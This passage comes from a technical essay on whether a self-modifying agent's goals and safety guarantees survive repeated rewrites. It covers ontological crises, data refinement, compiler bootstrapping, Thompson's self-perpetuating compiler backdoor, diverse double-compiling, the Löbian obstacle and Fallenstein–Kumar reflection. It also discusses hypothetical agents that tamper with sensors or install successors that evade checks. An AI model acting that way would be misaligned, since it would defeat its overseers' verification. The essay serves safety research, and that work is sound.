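The gamble is an improvement if the goal is to maximise average worth, as it would be at any probability above 7/11 (about 64 percent). But it is worse than staying with the agent if the goal is to reach at least 10.

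A useful intermediate standard, which economists call stochastic dominance, requires the successor to be no worse for every utility function that never scores a lower worth above a higher one. The successor that picks 15 meets this standard, but the gamble doesn't. Designers who use it have to rank the outcomes but needn't decide how much better each is than the next. *Multiobjective Preexpectation Reasoning for Probabilistic Programs* (2026) offers another compromise, a calculus that handles several objectives at once. The calculus resolves open choices in the program's favour, taking the highest score instead of the lowest. This is reasonable if the agent will make those choices itself, but too optimistic if someone else will.

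Some of these standards take more work to prove than others. A proof that covers every utility function at once has to match the two programs' outcomes, much as a compiler proof does, and it likewise remains valid if people revise the goal. With n possible outcomes and no open choices, this proof takes n comparisons of probabilities for each starting state. Proving stochastic dominance takes one fewer, because it requires comparing only the chance of reaching each level above the lowest.

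For a single utility function, the proof consists of calculating two average scores, and it must be repeated if the goal is revised. *Quantifier Elimination and Craig Interpolation, Quantitatively* (2025) shows how to compute a formula for the best and worst average automatically if the program uses only linear arithmetic and has no loops. If the program has loops, someone usually has to find a suitable bound on their effect, and no algorithm can do this in every case. Programs with loops matter most here because an agent that keeps observing and acting is itself a loop.

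### Storing a set as a list

So far the successor has acted differently from its parent but described the world in the same terms. It may also store its information in a new form. Programmers call this data refinement and prove it correct with an abstraction relation, which specifies which old states each new state can represent.

*Building a refinement checker for Z* (2011) gives a simple case. The old program keeps a set of items, up to some maximum number. The new program keeps a list without repeats. A list represents a set if the two contain the same items, so the set {3, 8} has two representations, "3, 8" and "8, 3". For a few typical operations, the proof goes as follows:

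| Operation | On the set | On the list | Why they still match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | empty set | empty list | Neither contains anything |
| Add a new item x | put x in the set | append x to the list | Both gain exactly x |
| Is x present? | test membership | scan the list | Both contain the same items |
| How many items? | size of the set | length of the list | The list has no repeats |

This is the kind of simulation proof that CompCert uses. Some valid data refinements need a second rule that works backwards from the final state, but the two rules together are enough to prove all of them.

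Any goal about the old states carries over, however different the new code looks, because each list represents exactly one set. For example, "8 is in the set" becomes "8 occurs in the list". If U scores sets, the successor can score a list by converting it to the set it represents and applying U.

The proof fails if the new form drops information the program still needs. Suppose the successor records only how many items there are. Then {3, 8} and {3, 5} both become "2", and the successor cannot determine whether 8 is present. Morgan proves more generally that a developer can delete a set of variables if the program uses them only to update variables in that set, but not if it copies one of their values into a variable that remains.

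Even an exact data refinement may depend on facts that the old vocabulary cannot express. Morgan considers a program that adds up a bag of numbers (a set that allows repeats) by taking out one number at a time. The new version stores the numbers in an array and uses a counter n to mark its place. Increasing n by one has the same effect as moving the number x to the "already added" bag only if x is at position n of the array. Bags have no positions, so the old vocabulary cannot state this condition. Morgan carries the condition along as a temporary miracle, then removes it by showing that the preceding line always makes it true.

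### When the old goal refers to something the new model lacks

A programmer can decide that a list stands for a set, but the states in an agent's model of the world are meant to stand for things outside the program, and the agent may discover that some of those things don't exist as described. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an ontological crisis. An ontology here is the set of states or objects an agent uses to model its surroundings.

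In de Blanc's example, an agent that knows only classical physics has the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature, and its programmers define temperature by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts a quantum model in which atoms are not basic objects and may not appear at all, so it can no longer calculate its utility.

Defining utility in terms of the agent's sensor readings would avoid the problem, because the readings remain the same whatever the model. De Blanc rejects this because designers care about the world outside, and an agent that values readings has a reason to tamper with its sensors. The alternative is to translate the utility function. If U scores the states of the old model and φ maps each state of the new model to a state of the old one, the agent can score a new state by applying φ and then U. The list inherited its score from the set in the same way, except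 that φ may give a probability for each old state instead of picking one, in which case the agent averages the scores, weighted by those probabilities.

De Blanc proposes a way to find φ for models with a finite number of hidden states. Each model contains, for every action x, a table Tˣ of the probabilities of moving from one hidden state to another, and a table A of the probabilities of each sensor reading in each state. The method looks for two mappings, φ from new to old and φ⁻¹ from old to new, that make each model a good simulator of the other:

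1. Start with a state of the new model and use φ to translate it into the old one.
2. Use the old model to predict the effect of an action.
3. Use φ⁻¹ to translate the result back, and compare it with the new model's own prediction.
4. Do the same starting from the old model, and compare the two models' predictions of sensor readings as well.

De Blanc measures each mismatch by the Kullback–Leibler divergence D, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another. With subscript 0 for the old model and 1 for the new one, the method minimises

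Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹).

De Blanc tested this on an agent in a corridor. The agent believes that the corridor has four positions, can step left or right, and sees only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then learns that the corridor has five positions. A simple search from random starting points found several solutions. The best of ten runs mapped each end of the new corridor to the same end of the old one, and mapped the new middle position to the two old inner positions with a probability of about one half each. The translated utility is 1 at the right end and 0 elsewhere, as most people would expect.

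The mapping is less exact away from the ends. De Blanc says that a round trip through both mappings leaves each state nearly unchanged, but the new middle position returns to itself with a probability of only 0.276. This does no harm when only the right end has value. If the old positions had been worth 0, 1, 2 and 3, the new middle position would be worth about 1.5, which also seems sensible.

De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it is impractical for large models. The method also assumes that the agent's sensors and actions stay the same, and it doesn't cover continuous quantities or models that divide time differently.

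De Blanc's requirement that the mapping depend only on the models' structure, not on their state labels, creates a more basic difficulty. Suppose the vaccine-store agent's old model has two hidden states, "potent" and "spoiled", which no sensor can tell apart and no action can change. Swapping them changes none of the predictions, so a mapping that translates the new model's spoiled vaccine as "potent" fits exactly as well as the correct one. The method therefore works best for goals that depend on states that affect the agent's observations, although de Blanc had hoped to give agents goals that go beyond their observations.

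Somebody has to fix the translation φ before an acceptance check can start on a proof that the successor refines the goal. A data refinement proof shows that the old and new versions of each operation match under that translation. De Blanc's search returns the best translation it can find, even if it is a poor one, so φ becomes part of the trusted base.

### Which concepts survive a new model?

Later writers have tried to make the problem more precise. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* considers an agent that should make as much diamond as possible, measured by the number of carbon atoms bound to four other carbon atoms. The Alignment Forum's *ontology identification* supposes that the agent can consider only models based on the classical physics of 1900, although its universe is nuclear and quantum-mechanical. Giving the agent better physics would raise new questions. For example,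 carbon atoms can have different numbers of neutrons, and a definition written before anyone knew about neutrons doesn't settle whether all carbon atoms count.

*Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (2016), a thesis from the University of Tartu, argues that this is a family of problems of varying difficulty. One group concerns granularity, where the new model describes the same things in finer detail. Suppose the vaccine-store agent used to record whole degrees and now records tenths. If the mapping rounds to the nearest degree, 4.6 and 5.4 both become 5 and receive the same score. The translated goal is not wrong, but it gives no guidance on choices that the old model couldn't represent.

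De Blanc suggested studying how people cope with such changes. The essay *ontological crisis in humans* proposes that people mostly keep their everyday model and their old values, without translating those values, and use modern physics only for particular calculations. An agent could do the same by predicting with the new model and evaluating with the old one. It would still need some link between the two, though perhaps only for the situations it meets.

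In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask which concepts are certain to survive when a new model replaces an old one. The two models make the same predictions about two observable things, such as two separate portions of a gas. Each model has a hidden variable that fully explains the connection between the portions, so once its value is known, observing one portion gives no further information about the other. Wentworth and Lorell prove that the old hidden variable must be a function of the new one, whatever the new model, exactly when each portion alone is enough to determine the old variable.

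If the old variable can be recovered from each portion alone, the two portions share that information. The new variable explains everything they share, so it must contain the information too. Conversely, a new model may use the complete state of either portion as its hidden variable. For an old concept to be recoverable from the new variable in both cases, it must be recoverable from each portion alone.

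Temperature meets the condition, at least approximately, for a gas in equilibrium. You can determine the temperature from any sizeable portion of the gas, and given the temperature, distant portions are nearly independent. De Blanc's agent could therefore keep its goal when it moves to quantum physics. The theorem also tolerates small errors. In one example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000, and the side that wins one batch nearly always wins the other. Any model that explains the connection between the batches must leave at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the winner, compared with 1 bit if both sides were equally likely to win.

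This is probably the best available answer to the temperature example, but it covers only some goals. Many pairs of observable things have no such shared variable. The condition of one vial of vaccine may leave no trace elsewhere in the store. The two models must also agree about the observations, but an agent often adopts a new model because the old one predicted badly. And the theorem guarantees only that a translation exists, so the agents still have to work out which concepts correspond, as Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge.

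Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, would involve people again to help with this. They assume that a person values a course of events by multiplying the strength of each of its features by a weight and adding up the results. Suppose the vaccine store's owner gives a weight of 3 to each day spent between 2 and 8 degrees, and a new model counts days between 2 and 5 separately from days between 5 and 8. The old feature is the sum of the two new ones, so giving each of them a weight of 3 preserves the owner's values exactly. Suitable weights can preserve a person's values in this way whenever each old feature is a weighted sum of new ones.

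Lang and Forré prove that if such a translation exists and also fits what the person believes on seeing the evidence, the new features can represent everything the person might value. To find the actual weights, the system also needs feedback on a wide enough range of cases. They suggest using large AI models to supply the features, but this proposal is preliminary and untested. The Alignment Research Center's *Eliciting latent knowledge* gives reason for caution about relying on human feedback here. It considers several ways to build richer training data so that an AI reports what it knows, and argues that none is sufficient, because the AI may model the world in terms that its human trainers don't share.

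## Does the guarantee survive many rewrites, including rewrites of the rewriter?

A long chain of refinements keeps its guarantee as long as somebody proves every step. An agent that rewrites itself thousands of times would do better with a proof that covers all the steps in advance. A verified compiler has such a proof. Its correctness theorem holds for every program it accepts, so the theorem also applies when the compiler compiles itself.

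### One proof for any number of rounds

Call a compiler correct if it preserves semantics. Suppose that engineers have proved two things: the compiler's source code, s, describes a correct compiler, and the first executable, C₀, is correct. C₀ compiles s to give C₁, C₁ compiles s to give C₂, and so on. By induction, every executable in the series is correct:

1. C₀ is correct by assumption.
2. Suppose Cₙ is correct. When it compiles s, the result, Cₙ₊₁, does only what s allows.
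3. Everything that s allows is correct compilation, so Cₙ₊₁ is correct too.

The engineers do the same amount of work for ten rounds as for 10,000. But they have to prove that s can never go wrong, because theorems like CompCert's guarantee little about source programs that can go wrong. The compiler might also reject s or run out of memory, which would end the series without violating the theorem.

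If people change the source code between rounds, each version needs a new proof for the third step. The second step doesn't change, so a slow, simple compiler can safely produce a much more sophisticated one.

### What an agent's invariant has to include

A compiler's purpose is to translate correctly, and doing so also ensures that the next compiler will be correct. Achieving an agent's goal usually doesn't ensure that the agent's successor will achieve it too. Suppose the vaccine-store agent's acceptance check requires a proof that the successor will keep the store between 2 and 8 degrees for as long as the successor is running. The guarantee lasts for only one generation, because the proof doesn't cover how the successor chooses its own successor. It might install a program that switches the compressor off.

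One could require a safe agent to install only safe successors, but this defines "safe" in terms of itself and gives the acceptance check nothing definite to test. A workable invariant names a particular check, V, and has two parts:

- the agent's own actions meet the goal;
- the agent changes its code only by installing programs that V has accepted.

If V accepts only programs that satisfy both parts, the induction works as it does for compilers. The second part has to cover every way the code could change, including a stray write to the memory that holds the program. A successor may run a faster version of V if someone proves that the faster version accepts nothing that V would reject. Replacing V with a more permissive check is harder, because the agent has to trust proofs that its old check would have rejected.

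### Why self-compilation stops improving

Two lines of algebra show why a deterministic compiler gains nothing more after it first compiles itself. Let F(x) be the executable that s prescribes for a program x. Any executable that implements s turns x into F(x). If C₀ implements s, then:

C₁ = C₀(s) = F(s)

C₂ = C₁(s) = F(s) = C₁

Every later round gives C₁ again.

Engineers often start from a different compiler, which adds one useful round. Suppose s implements an optimisation the old compiler lacks. The old compiler turns s into a slow executable that produces fast code. That executable then compiles s into a fast executable that also produces fast code, and the series stops there.

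This lets programmers test a compiler easily by compiling it three times and comparing the last two results. Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, calls this the compiler bootstrap test and notes that many compilers, including GCC, use it. If the compiler is deterministic, a difference means something is wrong. A match proves much less, because the test exercises only the language features the compiler's own source code uses. For example, a compiler that gets decimal division wrong will pass if it never divides decimals itself.

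A compiler that searches can keep improving for longer. Suppose s specifies that the compiler tries variants of a program for one hour and keeps the fastest. A faster executable tries more variants in the hour, so it may find an even faster version of itself. The induction still holds, since it requires only that each result be correct. But the bootstrap test stops working, because a difference between rounds no longer indicates an error. The gains will probably shrink, since a search through a fixed, finite set of variants cannot do better than the best one in the set.

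### How CakeML compiled itself

The induction needs a first executable that is correct, and this is a weak point for compilers such as CompCert, which rely on unverified tools to produce it. Kumar closes the gap for CakeML with a method called proof-grounded bootstrapping. The method has three requirements:

- someone has verified the compilation algorithm;
- the algorithm can be translated into the compiler's own source language;
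- the theorem prover can evaluate the algorithm by rewriting, which means replacing expressions with equal ones, as when a student simplifies (2 + 3) × 4 to 5 × 4 and then to 20.

The method combines three theorems, each about a different version of the compiler:

| Version of the compiler | Theorem | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Function in the prover's logic | Correctness | For every source program, the output implements the input |
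| CakeML source code | Certificate | This source code implements the function |
| Low-level code | Bootstrapping | Given this source code, the function returns exactly this list of instructions |

In Kumar's introductory example, a tool translates the compiler function into 247 CakeML declarations and proves the certificate theorem. The prover then evaluates the function on those declarations. Every rewriting step is an inference in the logic, so the result is a theorem that equates the compiler applied to its own source code with a concrete list of instructions. Kumar substitutes that list into the correctness theorem and uses the certificate theorem to conclude that the low-level code implements the compiler, all without using a compiler executable.

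Kumar then built the compiler into the complete CakeML system, which also runs the code it compiles. The final theorem is about the system's machine code for x86-64, a common type of processor. If the machine starts in the right state, the system either behaves according to CakeML's semantics or eventually runs out of memory.

The trusted base includes a mathematical model of the processor, as well as the software and hardware that the proof doesn't cover. Kumar calls the model naive. It covers only some of the instructions available to ordinary programs, leaves out virtual memory, and assumes that the program can read and write characters through the operating system.

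The CakeML team later repeated the process for a more ambitious compiler. *verified cakeml compiler backend* describes a version that translates programs through 12 intermediate languages and produces code for five processor architectures. According to CakeML's build instructions, bootstrapping in the logic takes several hours and may need at least 64 gigabytes of memory. Engineers do this once for each version of the source code, and can then run the executable outside the prover. The theorem covers whatever the executable compiles, including its own source code.

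### Correct source code, corrupt executable

If the first executable is wrong, correct source code may not help. Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, begins with a harmless case. In C, \v stands for the vertical tab character, whose numerical code is 11. To make a compiler support \v, Thompson puts the number 11 in the compiler's source code, compiles it and installs the result. Thompson then replaces the number with a circular definition, in effect "translate \v as \v", which works because the installed executable already translates \v as 11. Each executable passes the number on to the next, although the source code no longer contains it.

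Thompson's back door persists in the same way. Wheeler traces the idea to a 1974 security review of the Multics operating system, and reports that Thompson successfully tried the back door on another group at Bell Labs, which never noticed. The altered compiler also hid the change from the disassembler, a tool that displays machine code in readable form.

Here s is correct but C₀ is not, so the second step of the induction argument never applies. More rounds will not reveal the problem, because the corrupt executable reproduces itself when it compiles s, just as the correct executable F(s) does, and both pass the bootstrap test. Goerigk (2000), in *Compiler Verification Revisited*, proves that verifying the source code is not enough to guarantee a correct compiler. So an acceptance check for a self-modifying agent has to examine the code that will actually run, and thousands of stable generations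 are not in themselves evidence that the agent is preserving the right thing.

### Checking one compiler with another

Wheeler's answer to Thompson is called diverse double-compiling. Suppose we suspect an executable X, which is supposed to be the result of compiling s with itself. We take a second compiler, D, with a separate history, and proceed as follows:

1. D compiles s to give D₁. This differs from F(s), because D generates code in its own way, but it implements s.
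2. D₁ compiles s to give D₂. Since D₁ implements s, D₂ is F(s).
3. We compare D₂ with X. If they are identical, X implements s.

The method doesn't require D and X to generate the same code. In Wheeler's example, two C compilers translate a program that prints 2 + 2. The two executables will almost certainly differ, but both print 4. In diverse double-compiling, the output that corresponds to the 4 is a compiler.

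The argument assumes that D handles the programming language as s requires and contains no hidden change that affects these two compilations. D can be slow, and can even be malicious in other respects. The argument also assumes that the compiler s describes is deterministic, and that the machines and the comparison tool are trustworthy. Wheeler proves the result formally from assumptions like these and demonstrates the method on four compilers, including GCC and a deliberately corrupted Lisp compiler.

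D and X might still share an error. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, programs that different people had written to the same specification tended to fail on the same inputs. Wheeler replies that a self-perpetuating back door takes clever programming, so two compilers are extremely unlikely to acquire the same one by accident. Engineers can also repeat the check with several different compilers, and an attacker would then have to corrupt all of them. These arguments are persuasive when unconnected teams wrote the compilers, but less so if a single AI system wrote them all, because they might then share even an elaborate flaw.

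A match shows only that X corresponds to s, so somebody still has to establish that s is right. A verified bootstrap also establishes that s is right, because its theorem links the machine code to the semantics of the language. It also removes the old executable where Thompson's change was hidden. Kumar points out that an attacker would instead have to corrupt the theorem prover, so that it either detected when it was evaluating the compiler or substituted malicious code when a user exported the result. Checking the proof with other provers would reduce this risk, but Kumar says the proofs are too large for this to be practical without better tools.

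The two methods also work together. Wheeler suggests using a verified compiler as D. Even if it lacks many optimisations, it can check a faster, unverified compiler that people use every day.

### How the risks add up

The case for proof over testing depends on how risk accumulates across rewrites. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* aims for no rewrite to add a significant risk of its own.

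The table extends the earlier example, in which each rewrite had an independent 0.1 percent chance of going wrong. It compares that example with a proof-based system that has an illustrative 1 percent chance of relying on a false axiom or a wrong model. The last column adds a one-in-a-million risk per rewrite, for example from hardware faults.

| Rewrites | Independent risk of 0.1% each | Shared risk of 1% | Shared risk plus one in a million each |
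|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.0% | 99% | 99.0% |
| 100 | 90.5% | 99% | 99.0% |
| 1,000 | 36.8% | 99% | 98.9% |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 99% | 98.0% |

The two approaches are about equally safe after ten rewrites, but beyond that the one with independent risk becomes less safe. For a 99 percent chance of surviving 10,000 rewrites, the independent risk would have to be about one in a million per rewrite. Showing with 95 percent confidence that the risk is that low would take about three million trials without a failure. *Tiling Agents* therefore rejects statistical testing for changes that could be catastrophic, such as changes to code that affects how the agent represents or interprets its goals.

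The figures for testing are probably too pessimistic, because mistakes are rarely independent. A successor that differs only slightly from a working parent will usually work too. Correlation also limits how much extra tests help. Two tests that each miss 1 percent of errors would together miss only 0.01 percent if their misses were independent, but Knight and Leveson's result suggests that tests often miss the same errors.

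The main objection to relying on proof is that if the trusted base contains an error, every generation inherits it and no later proof will expose it. *Specifying verified x86 software from scratch* (2019) warns that if a theorem prover has a bug, someone may exploit the bug to prove that there isn't one, so a prover stays in the trusted base even after verifying itself. CakeML did not yet have a self-verifying prover. *Metamath Zero* (2019) points out that the CakeML compiler could not run HOL4, the prover that checks the compiler's own proof.

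The table also simplifies by treating the trusted base as either sound or broken. A real proof checker may well contain a flaw that people rarely encounter, as Monniaux and Boulmé's estimate of about one critical bug a year in Coq suggests. If each rewrite has a 0.1 percent chance of running into the flaw, the chance that 10,000 rewrites all avoid it is 0.005 percent, no better than with testing. A checker that almost never fails in ordinary use is therefore not good enough for a long series of rewrites.

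Proof still has an important advantage over testing, because its weaknesses are confined to the axioms, the models and the checker. People can study these before the first rewrite, and compare several checkers written by different teams. With testing, each new successor may fail in a way nobody has looked for.

This advantage is clearest for exact reasoning about code. In logic, adding new facts never invalidates an old proof, so a theorem proved in the first generation still holds in the ten-thousandth if its axioms are true. Probabilistic reasoning lacks this property, since new evidence can turn a good bet into a bad one, so *Tiling Agents* leaves open how to extend its approach to agents that act on probabilities.

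A bug in a proof checker is harder to recover from if engineers find it after an agent has used the checker to approve its own replacements. With an ordinary proof checker, they can fix the bug and check the old proofs again. With a self-replacing agent, they have to recheck every rewrite since the bug appeared, and they cannot safely delegate this to the current agent, because the faulty checker approved it. They would need an independent checker or an early version of the agent that they had kept separate from the rewrites.

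## Can a system safely replace its own proof checker?

An agent that relies on proofs may have reason to replace its proof checker, for instance to check long proofs faster or to accept arguments that the old checker has no rules for.

*Proof-producing reflection for HOL* (Fallenstein and Kumar, 2015) uses the example of an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but may replace itself with an updated version. Suppose the replacement mechanism, which includes the acceptance check and the proof checker, always stays the same. The mechanism installs an update only if a proof shows that the update is safe until its next replacement, and if the update contains the same replacement mechanism or none at all. Engineers then have to establish only once that the checker accepts only valid proofs and that the conclusions of valid proofs are true. Induction then carries safety from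 each version to the next, for any number of versions.

Suppose an update may also change the mechanism that checks updates. The system must then require a proof that the update is safe, including whatever it may later install. Such a proof needs a step like "if the new checker accepts a proof that the next version is safe, then the next version is safe". This is a reflection principle, a statement of the form "if this is provable in the logic, then it is true". If later versions may also change the checking mechanism, their proofs need the same step, so the principle has to work repeatedly.

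### What a logic cannot prove about itself

Two theorems explain why such a principle is hard to get. Here, T is a consistent logic that includes basic arithmetic. Logicians can encode programs and proofs as numbers, so T can express statements about its own proofs. The notation □φ means "φ has a proof in T", and ⊥ means a contradiction such as 0 = 1.

- **Gödel's second incompleteness theorem:** T does not prove ¬□⊥. In words, a consistent logic cannot prove its own consistency.
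- **Löb's theorem:** if T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ. In words, T can establish "if φ is provable, then φ is true" only for statements φ that it proves anyway.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the case of Löb's theorem in which φ is ⊥. The statement □⊥ → ⊥ is equivalent to ¬□⊥, so if T proved its own consistency, it would also prove ⊥.

The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence L that refers to itself. L is equivalent to "if L has a proof in T, then φ", written □L → φ. Gödel showed how to construct such sentences.

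1. Suppose T proves L. Then T proves □L → φ, because that is what L means. T can also confirm the proof of L by computation, so it proves □L, and therefore φ.
2. T includes enough arithmetic to carry out this argument itself, so T proves □L → □φ.
3. Now assume that T proves □φ → φ. Together with the previous line, this gives □L → φ.
4. But □L → φ is equivalent to L, so T proves L.
5. Since T proves L, it also proves □L, again by computation.
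6. From □L → φ and □L, T proves φ.

### Why an agent cannot simply trust its copy

*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, which presents research by Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, applies this to agents. A tiling agent approves the construction of agents much like itself, so the design repeats like a pattern of tiles. In the simplest version, the agent takes an action only after proving in T that the action achieves its goal.

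Suppose that a parent considers building a child with the same logic and the same rule. Write G(b) for "action b would achieve the goal". By reading the child's code, the parent can prove, for every action b:

the child does b → □G(b)

To approve the child, the parent needs to prove:

the child does b → G(b)

The missing step is □G(b) → G(b). By Löb's theorem, T proves this only for actions it can already prove good. Because of this limit, called the Löbian obstacle, the parent can prove that the child will act only on the same kind of proof the parent uses, but cannot conclude that the child's actions will be good.

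Suppose the vaccine-store agent's child can switch off the compressor for a week. The parent would have to prove that if the child can prove the vaccines will stay cold that week, then they will. No such proof by the child should exist, because the parent can prove that the vaccines would spoil. But proving that the child has no such proof would amount to proving that T is consistent, which Gödel's theorem rules out. Adding a general axiom that everything provable in T is true, with T including the new axiom, would be worse. By Löb's theorem, the extended logic would prove every statement, including that switching off the compressor is safe.

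MIRI's *New report* (2015) explains why the parent can't vet a smarter child by predicting and checking each of its actions. An agent that could predict its successor's actions in detail would already be as smart as the successor, so it has to reason about a smarter successor in abstract terms. Fallenstein and Nate Soares call this the Vingean principle, and they call reliable reasoning of this kind Vingean reflection.

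Another approach is to give each child a weaker logic than its parent's. Adding the axiom "everything provable in the original T is true" to T produces a stronger logic that can justify a child that uses T. Repeating this gives a tower of logics, which Alan Turing and Solomon Feferman studied before anyone applied them to agents. But an agent that starts ten levels up can approve only ten generations, each able to prove less than the one before. Starting at an infinite level doesn't help, because any descending sequence of levels still ends after finitely many steps.

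### Buying a reflection principle with large cardinals

Fallenstein and Kumar's construction avoids this loss. They work in higher-order logic (HOL), which several proof assistants use, including HOL4 and HOL Light. They define a copy of the logic inside itself, which they call "inner HOL", and call the logic in which they reason "outer HOL".

The construction builds on an earlier result about models. A model is a collection of mathematical objects in which the axioms of a logic hold. In *Self-Formalisation of Higher-Order Logic*, Kumar, Arthan and colleagues proved in HOL4 that the rules of inner HOL are sound, so everything it proves is true in all of its models. This doesn't contradict Gödel, because the theorem leaves open whether any model exists. If HOL were inconsistent, it would have no models, and the theorem would still be true but would guarantee nothing about what HOL proves.

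Fallenstein and Kumar therefore have to assume that a model exists, which they do by assuming that there is a strongly inaccessible cardinal. A cardinal is the size of a set. A strongly inaccessible cardinal is an uncountable size that cannot be reached from smaller sets, either by collecting all the subsets of one or by combining fewer than that many of them. A collection this large can serve as a complete universe of sets, in which every statement of inner HOL has a meaning.

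Proving the reflection principle then takes two steps. First, if inner HOL proves φ, the soundness theorem implies that φ is true in this model. Second, φ means the same inside the model as outside, so φ is true. Most of the work went into the second step, because the model must contain faithful copies of the numbers, functions and user-defined concepts that φ mentions. Fallenstein and Kumar wrote software that constructs these copies for each φ and proves that they match the originals.

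However, this principle works only once. Outer HOL assumes an inaccessible cardinal, but the inner proof of φ may use only the ordinary axioms. For the inner proof to assume one such cardinal, outer HOL needs two, one larger than the other. In general, n cardinals inside require n + 1 outside, so each reflection reduces the number of cardinals that can be assumed by one.

The software also had problems that the theory had not predicted. According to MIRI's *New paper*, the most important came from HOL's polymorphism, the use of variables that stand for any type of object. For example, the obvious way to mention the cardinal inside φ introduced the assumption that the cardinal was smaller than itself.

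### How the two counts cancel

To reuse the principle, Fallenstein and Kumar count both inaccessible cardinals and updates. LCA t, for "large-cardinal assumption", means that there are t strongly inaccessible cardinals nested inside one another. LCA 0 requires only enough room for HOL's basic infinite type. Safe t v means that version v of the operating system, and any updated versions it permits, behave safely for t updates. Safe 0 v covers only v itself, while Safe 1 v also covers any version that v may install.

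The replacement mechanism installs v only if it receives a proof in HOL of this statement:

for every t, LCA t ⇒ Safe t v

The initial version, v₀, satisfies the same statement:

1. Engineers prove Safe 0 v₀ directly. This means verifying everything in v₀ except the replacement mechanism.
2. For any t, assume LCA (t + 1), and let v be any version that v₀ would install. The mechanism has received a proof that LCA t ⇒ Safe t v.
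3. Because there are t + 1 nested cardinals outside, HOL has a model in which LCA t is true. Safe t v is therefore true in that model, and by the correspondence it is true outside as well.
4. This holds for every v that v₀ may install, so v₀ is safe for one more update than v is. In symbols, Safe (t + 1) v₀.
5. So LCA (t + 1) ⇒ Safe (t + 1) v₀ for every t. Together with Safe 0 v₀, this is the required statement about v₀.

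Each reflection uses up one cardinal, and each replacement uses up one of the updates that the proof has to cover. The two numbers therefore fall together, as in this example with three updates:

| Version | Updates still to cover | Nested cardinals assumed |
|---|---|---|
| v₀ | 3 | 3 |
| v₁ | 2 | 2 |
| v₂ | 1 | 1 |
| v₃ | 0 | 0 |

Unlike the tower of ever weaker logics, this countdown exists only in the analysis. No version stores a counter, because each proof covers every t at once. Every generation uses the same logic and requires a proof of the same statement about its successor. An update may completely redesign the replacement mechanism if someone can prove that statement about the result.

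One assumption remains, that LCA t is true for every t, and HOL cannot prove it. Fallenstein and Kumar point out that it holds in a model built from a Mahlo cardinal, a still larger infinity whose size equals the number of inaccessible cardinals below it. They add that assuming a Mahlo cardinal exists is not uncommon in set theory.

For a property like "the file is never overwritten", the guarantee requires only that assuming the cardinals exist doesn't lead to a contradiction, not that they do exist. Suppose the mechanism accepted a version v that overwrote the file after s further updates. HOL could retrace this finite run step by step and prove that Safe s v is false. But the mechanism accepted v because of a proof that LCA s ⇒ Safe s v, so HOL could also prove that LCA s is false. Assuming the cardinals exist would then lead to a contradiction.

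The mathematics is convincing, but Fallenstein and Kumar built only the software that proves the reflection principles and left a working self-modifying system for future work.

### Milawa: a faster checker that proves nothing new

A system that needs only a faster checker can avoid these assumptions, as the theorem prover Milawa does. *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound* (Davis and Myreen, 2015) describes how Milawa starts with a kernel of 1,700 lines of Lisp containing a simple proof checker. During start-up, Milawa replaces this checker with a series of more powerful ones, up to "level 11". The level 2 checker can apply rules of propositional logic in a single step, level 10 adds conditional rewriting, and level 11 accepts whole proof strategies. At each level, the old checker verifies a proof about the new one before Milawa switches to it.

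As Fallenstein and Kumar explain, the proof has to show that every statement provable with the new checker was already provable with the old one. For example, suppose the old checker lets a proof swap only two neighbouring terms of a sum at a time, and the new one accepts any reordering in one step. Someone proves that swapping neighbours can produce every reordering. The new checker therefore allows much shorter proofs, but no new theorems.

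The Löbian obstacle doesn't arise, because the system only has to prove that the old checker can prove anything the new one can. If □ₙφ means that the new checker can prove φ and □ₒφ means that the old one can, the system has to prove □ₙφ → □ₒφ. It never has to prove □ₒφ → φ, which would mean that φ is true if the old checker can prove it. The result also holds for a series of checkers, since anything that level 11 proves is provable at level 10, and so on down to the kernel.

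Someone still has to establish that the kernel proves only true statements. Davis and Myreen did this in HOL4, outside Milawa, by proving that Milawa's logic is sound, that the kernel's source code follows the logic, and that the program that runs the Lisp code does so correctly. That program consists of 8,200 lines of verified machine code and 200 lines of unverified C start-up code. The final theorem is that Milawa will never prove a false statement, whatever extensions a user adds. Gödel's theorem doesn't rule this out because the proof uses a different logic from Milawa's own.

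Fallenstein and Kumar cite a 1995 review by John Harrison, who found no evidence that this kind of extension to a proof checker had ever made an otherwise infeasible proof feasible, though it sometimes made checking significantly faster. They add that a related technique was later instrumental in the machine-checked proof of the four-colour theorem. For an agent that has to check thousands of long proofs, speed alone could be a good reason to change the checker.

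### Proving nothing new or proving only truths

Fallenstein and Kumar suggest that an extensible version of HOL could instead require a proof that the new checker is sound. The new checker could then accept theorems that the old one could not prove, as long as they are true.

| | Milawa's test | Soundness test |
|---|---|---|
| What someone must prove | The old checker could already prove every theorem of the new one | Every theorem of the new checker is true |
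| Shortcuts for old arguments | Accepts them | Accepts them |
| New axioms | Rejects them unless they were already provable | Accepts them if someone can show that they are true |
| Extra assumption | None | The logic has a model |

Suppose a new checker adds the axiom "HOL is consistent". Milawa's test would reject the checker, because HOL, if consistent, cannot prove its own consistency. The soundness test could accept it if we assume that an inaccessible cardinal exists, because HOL then has a model, and a logic with a model is consistent. But the designers would have to accept that assumption first, so they would be choosing in advance how far the system may extend its logic.

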